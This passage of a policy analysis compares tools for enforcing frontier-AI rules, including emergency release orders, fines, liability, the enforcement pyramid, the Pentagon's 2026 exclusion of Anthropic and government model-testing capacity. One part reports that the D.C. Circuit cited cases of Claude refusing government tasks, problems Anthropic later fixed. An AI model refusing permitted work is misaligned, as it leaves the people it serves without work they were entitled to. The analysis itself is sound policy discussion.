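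A bigger danger is that large developers could influence the regulator's decisions. The FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will and who can overrule the official responsible for AI security. Anthropic has suggested a duty to treat equally capable models alike. This would help, because a developer could then cite an earlier decision on a rival's model in court.

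The free-speech objection is that stopping someone from publishing a model is government censorship. It has some basis in American law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The objection is stronger for a developer that publishes its weights for others to study than for one that sells access to a hosted service. The government could reply that it is restricting what the model does, regardless of the ideas the code expresses.

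If courts did treat a release as speech, the procedure for blocking it would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed advance censorship of films only if the censor had the burden of proof and a court could rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary at the hearing, but a 40-day wait for a judge could be hard to defend. It would be legally safer for an order to expire within a week unless a judge confirmed it, and officials could still act on the first day.

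Reviewing every model before release could also delay access for people who want to use it for defence. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six model releases in one three-month period. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, or two if each took 30. An emergency power avoids this queue because most models never face an order. The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary exempt particular users, so a hospital's security team could keep using a model after the public lost access. However, officials may learn of a danger only after release, when it may already be too late to withdraw an open-weight model.

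### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, whichever model the attacker uses. Unlike a power to block a release, it also works against a model that has been stolen or that a foreign company has published.

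Anthropic devotes half of its framework to resilience. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists DNA synthesis screening, early-warning systems for new outbreaks and stockpiles of protective equipment. For cyberattacks, it recommends strengthening software the internet depends on, replacing outdated systems and giving technical help to operators of critical infrastructure. These measures would be worth having even if every American developer were careful, although a developer has an obvious interest in sharing the cost of safety with taxpayers.

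Anthropic acknowledges that outbreak surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take years to build, while a single model release can create a new danger. Resilience measures therefore cannot replace a power to block releases. But a short block does little by itself against biological weapons, so governments would need to start funding these measures well before an emergency order was needed.

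## How the enforcement tools compare

An emergency order is the most drastic way to enforce a rule on AI developers. Among other things, governments can also fine a company, require it to get a licence, require audits or incident reports, refuse to buy from it, let victims sue it, or prosecute its executives.

| Tool | Speed | Information needed | Right of appeal | Cost to lawful users | Once weights are public |
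|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Months or years | High: proof of a breach | Strong | Low | Punishes the developer but leaves the copies |
| Order to restrict or recall | Hours or days | Low to issue, high to justify | Varies, and may come too late to matter | High | Stops only the developer's own distribution |
| Licence before release | Weeks or months of waiting | High: a full review of each model | Usually strong | Medium: everyone waits | No use afterwards, but can prevent publication |
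| Audit | Usually yearly | High: access to internal records | Little to appeal against | Low | Little use |
| Incident report | One to fifteen days | Low: the developer supplies it | Little to appeal against | Very low | Warns others, if the developer hears of the misuse |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Days | Low | Exists, but the exclusion may continue meanwhile | Medium: agencies and contractors lose a supplier | Costs the developer sales but leaves the copies |
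| Civil liability | Years | High: proof of harm and its cause | Strong | Low | Victims can sue, if they can trace the model |
| Criminal penalties | Years | Very high: proof beyond reasonable doubt | Very strong | Low | Can reach the attacker, if police find them |

These ratings are rough, since much depends on how lawmakers write each power. Orders and exclusions are fast because officials can act before proving their case in court, but this also makes mistakes more likely. A fine has almost no effect on ordinary users because the model stays available during the legal dispute, which is a serious drawback if it is helping attackers. Audits and incident reports provide evidence that officials need to use the other tools well, but they don't punish anyone by themselves.

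Only a licensing authority, or an order issued in time, can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. After publication, criminal law has the widest reach because it applies to the attacker, whichever model they used. Fines and lawsuits can still make the next developer more careful.

### When a fine deters

To deter a company that cares only about money, the expected fine must be greater than what the company expects to gain by breaking the rule. If a regulator imposes a fine F with probability p, the expected fine is pF.

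A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could save $50 million by skipping a control, such as special hardware to protect its model weights. The maximum fine for a first violation under the California, New York and Illinois laws is $1 million, so the developer would be $49 million better off even if it were certain to pay the fine. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, which would deter the developer if its chance of paying were above 50/600, or about 8%.

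| Fine | Amount for this developer | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| First violation of a state law | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $60 million | 83% |
| Three weeks at the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum | $210 million | 24% |
| RAND's suggested cap of 2% of revenue | $400 million | 12.5% |
| EU maximum | $600 million | 8% |

The second row matters because regulators can impose less than the maximum fine. If developers expect the Commission to fine them a tenth of the maximum, it would have to catch most offenders to deter violations.

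New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for each violation after the first, so 18 violations could cost the developer $52 million, slightly more than it saved. But if the chance of paying were only 10%, the state would need to prove 168 violations for the expected fine to exceed the saving. Whether it could prove that many would depend on how a court counted violations, which the laws don't specify.

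The savings can also recur. Suppose skipping the control saves $50 million a year and the regulator has a 5% chance of noticing each year. Over ten years, the chance of getting caught at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A single $600 million fine for the whole period would then have an expected cost of about $240 million, while the savings could reach $500 million. A regulator can counter this by adding the accumulated savings to the fine.

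The calculation also leaves out reputation. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of how governments get businesses to obey rules, describes interviews with executives whose companies had gone through public scandals. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about the bad publicity and regarded their reputations as priceless. A $1 million fine might therefore worry an AI developer far more if it came with a detailed public finding, especially if the developer sells to banks and hospitals.

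A fine can deter only a violation that somebody chose to commit. OpenAI's failure to notice the Hugging Face intrusion for a week looks more like poor monitoring than a deliberate attempt to save money. Larger fines give companies a reason to improve their monitoring, but an inspector who points out the gap would probably help more.

The sum compares the fine with what the company gains, and its biggest omission is how much everyone else could lose. If a regulator had a 10% chance of imposing a fine, the fine would have to be $1 trillion for its expected value to match $100 billion in damage. No AI developer could pay that, and shareholders can't lose more than their investment.

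### Why severe harms need rules set in advance

Civil liability has the same problem. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares making companies pay for accidents with requiring them to meet a safety standard beforehand, and finds that liability gives companies too little reason to be careful if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full.

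The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets this out formally. A company spends x on safety, and an accident that would do harm h happens with probability a(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of spending for society minimises x + a(x)h. If the company has assets y and victims sue successfully with probability q, it instead minimises x + a(x) × q × min(h, y). It ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets and discounts the rest by the chance that victims don't sue successfully.

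For example, suppose an AI-assisted attack would do $100 billion in damage, the developer has $20 billion in assets, and a lawsuit has a one in two chance of succeeding. The developer's expected loss from an attack is half its assets, or $10 billion. A $50 million safeguard that lowers the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the developer, so a developer that considers only its own costs will skip it.

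For AI, q may be well below one half. Shavell notes that victims of health and environmental harms often cannot trace the harm to its source. A hospital whose computers stop working may never learn which model helped the attacker, and finding out is even harder if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machine.

Rules set in advance avoid both problems because they apply even when victims could not sue or the company could not pay for the harm. But in Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might cause, so it sets one standard suited to the average. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous ones. The EU and the three states try to avoid this by letting each developer design its own safeguards.

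Shavell concludes that combining a standard with liability is generally best. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the fear of lawsuits makes the riskier companies do more than it requires. But if companies are very unlikely to be sued or could pay only a tiny part of the damage, liability adds nothing, and the standard alone must control the risk.

If a criminal uses an AI model to help do $500 million of damage to a retailer, a large developer can pay for it, so liability can usefully supplement a basic security rule. A biological attack could do far more damage than any developer could pay for, so the rules for biological capabilities have to be strict enough to work without liability.

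In an extension of the model, regulators have another advantage because they may know something about the danger that companies do not. They can then correct for companies that underestimate it. For instance, an intelligence agency might know that a foreign state is planning to steal model weights.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) also considers administrative costs. These are often lower under liability, because courts deal only with actual accidents, while inspectors also have to check companies that would never have caused one. But there are so few frontier developers that inspecting all of them would cost little compared with the damage from one serious attack.

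This theory does not fully fit current AI laws because Shavell assumes that a company must meet the standard before it can operate. That assumption describes a licence better than a rule backed by a fine, which a company can break if it is willing to take the risk. A safety rule with a $1 million penalty could leave the developer in the earlier example with almost as little reason to be careful as it would have without the rule.

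*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, contends that AI's possible harms are so hard to predict that liability is unlikely to make developers take full account of them. Shavell's basic model assumes that companies know their own risks, so if developers do not, liability would work worse than his formula suggests. Unpredictability is also a problem for regulators, because an approval test can detect only the dangers its designers thought of.

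Compulsory insurance could help with smaller disasters. It would provide money for victims, and an insurer could demand better security before it issued a policy. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can regulate companies only as far as the law makes those companies liable. Insurance pays only up to the policy's limit, so it would leave most of a $100 billion loss uncovered.

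### Why regulators need mild sanctions as well

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishing every violation severely would make regulation less effective. They draw on Braithwaite's fieldwork in industries including coal mining, medicines and nursing homes, where he found that the same manager could be greedy on one occasion and conscientious on another. Managers acting out of greed exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion, but relying mostly on punishment loses the goodwill of those acting conscientiously.

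In an "enforcement pyramid", the regulator starts with advice and persuasion, then imposes increasingly severe sanctions if a company keeps refusing to comply. The top sanction is drastic, such as taking away the company's licence. The regulator rarely has to use it, but companies take the advice more seriously because they know it exists.

The argument draws on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz treated regulation as a repeated game in which both sides do best in the long run by cooperating, although each is tempted to cheat. He found that "tit for tat" often works well. Under this strategy, the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it until it complies again, so a company that always cheats gets away with it only once.

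Gentle inspectors may also learn more. *Responsive Regulation* describes safety directors at coal mines who privately told inspectors about a danger that head office would not pay to fix and showed them the files. Inspectors who behaved like police officers got little information. An employee on an AI company's security team might confide in an inspector who visited regularly, but the California, New York and Illinois laws do not provide for such visits.

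Persuasion and fines fail with some companies. A few nursing home owners reportedly resented government so much that they went out of business rather than comply. For such companies, Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to have sanctions that make further harm impossible, such as revoking a licence. A fine might not stop an AI developer determined to release a dangerous model on principle, but a ban enforced by a court could.

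The EU's powers over AI models come fairly close to a pyramid, ranging from requesting documents to ordering a recall. American officials have far fewer intermediate powers. State attorneys general can go to court for a small penalty, and the Commerce Department could send the letter that took Fable 5 offline. Neither had an ordinary way to order a developer to fix a particular safeguard within two weeks and fine it daily if it didn't.

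Tit for tat suits frontier AI in one respect, because a handful of companies deal with the same officials every few months. But it assumes that the regulator can tolerate being cheated once. A nursing home that cheats can do terrible harm to its residents, but a single violation by an AI developer could let someone steal a model and make it available to criminals everywhere. Tit for tat also works badly when the two sides meet only once. If a start-up publishes a dangerous model's weights and then closes, the regulator can't punish it by withdrawing cooperation.

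A regulator could begin with a warning for a late report or a poorly documented test, but go directly to an emergency order when it has good evidence that a model is giving expert help with a biological weapon. The law would need to say which dangers justify skipping the milder measures, so that officials couldn't treat any disagreement as an emergency.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

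Refusing to do business with a company is one of the quickest sanctions a government has. The Pentagon used it against Anthropic in 2026, but that dispute was over limits the company wanted to keep.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to give in. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labeling it a supply-chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

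After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws. According to Lawfare, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) can keep a supplier out of potentially all federal contracts, while section 3252, a separate defence law, covers only Pentagon contracts. Before this case, the only publicly reported use of these powers was in September 2025.

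The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries or questions. The company feared that the full restrictions would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. That loss would be thousands of times the maximum fine for a first violation under the state AI laws, so exclusion can deter a company that a fine would barely affect. It would have little effect on a developer whose customers don't include government agencies or their contractors.

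Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin paused the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

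The government's evidence was thin. It gave its entire rationale in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions the memo was meant to justify. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which it would have been unlikely to do if it feared sabotage.

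The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1 on 25 September, rejecting Anthropic's free-speech and due-process arguments and its reading of the law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

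National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government did not have to show hostile intent. Under this reading, an American supplier's restrictions on how the government uses its technology can themselves count as a supply-chain risk. The FASCSA restrictions therefore remain in force despite Anthropic's win in California.

The appeals process gave the company limited protection. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that FASCSA lets a supplier petition the court within 60 days of notice. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and its decision came more than six months after the petition, by which time a smaller company could have gone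 bankrupt.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

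The Pentagon's concern has some merit, because an army needs to know that its equipment will work, and a supplier that can forbid certain lawful uses makes planning harder. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that Lin gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from an essential supplier. The Pentagon's concern is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

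Some proposals would use the government's buying power to make AI companies more careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, would refuse federal contracts to developers that have not passed a safety review. The Pentagon used the same power against a company that would not remove limits on its products. If a refusal can count as evidence of a supply-chain risk, developers that want government business have a reason to make their models refuse less. Congress could reduce this conflict by listing the safety failures that justify exclusion and forbidding agencies to exclude a company from other work because of limits it openly sets on its products.

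### Regulators' ability to test models

In the deterrence calculation, p depends largely on whether a regulator can find violations. If the chance of a $600 million fine fell from 10% to 5%, the expected fine would drop from $60 million to $30 million, and skipping the $50 million control would again be profitable. Regulators also need someone who can tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one before issuing an emergency order, and a court may need an expert who does not work for the developer. Governments that cannot test models themselves must rely on what the company or its rivals tell them.

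The American testing centre, CAISI, is small. In *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), its parent agency put the centre's budget at $11.0 million in June and requested $28.0 million for the 2027 financial year, partly to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In Europe, the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began in August.

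A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $10 million in less than five hours. The $50 million it saved by skipping one control would fund CAISSI for five years at its current budget.

The centre has had trouble with leadership as well as money. The Associated Press reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April, that the replacement resigned after a few months, and that the centre has had no permanent leader since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. Some observers think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could change or suppress its findings to please the industry.

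The Pentagon case raises a further concern because the same administration buys AI models, judges their safety and punishes companies it disagrees with. If CAISI reported that a Claude model was dangerous, Anthropic's customers might reasonably wonder whether the result was political. The centre could address that doubt by publishing its methods and enough of its results for outside experts to check, with the dangerous details removed, but it has stopped publishing its research.

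Running a test is often cheap. A hundred typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network, would cost about $17,000. Designing a new test takes far more work, and agencies need new ones to replace those that models have already passed. A testing agency therefore has to spend most of its money on new tests and on skilled people, whom AI companies also want to hire. Governments can share some of this work, as AISI and CAISI did when they assessed Kimi K3 together. A fee on large developers, like the one New York will charge, could also give testers a steadier income than funding that Congress votes on each year, provided the companies had no say in how the agency spent it.
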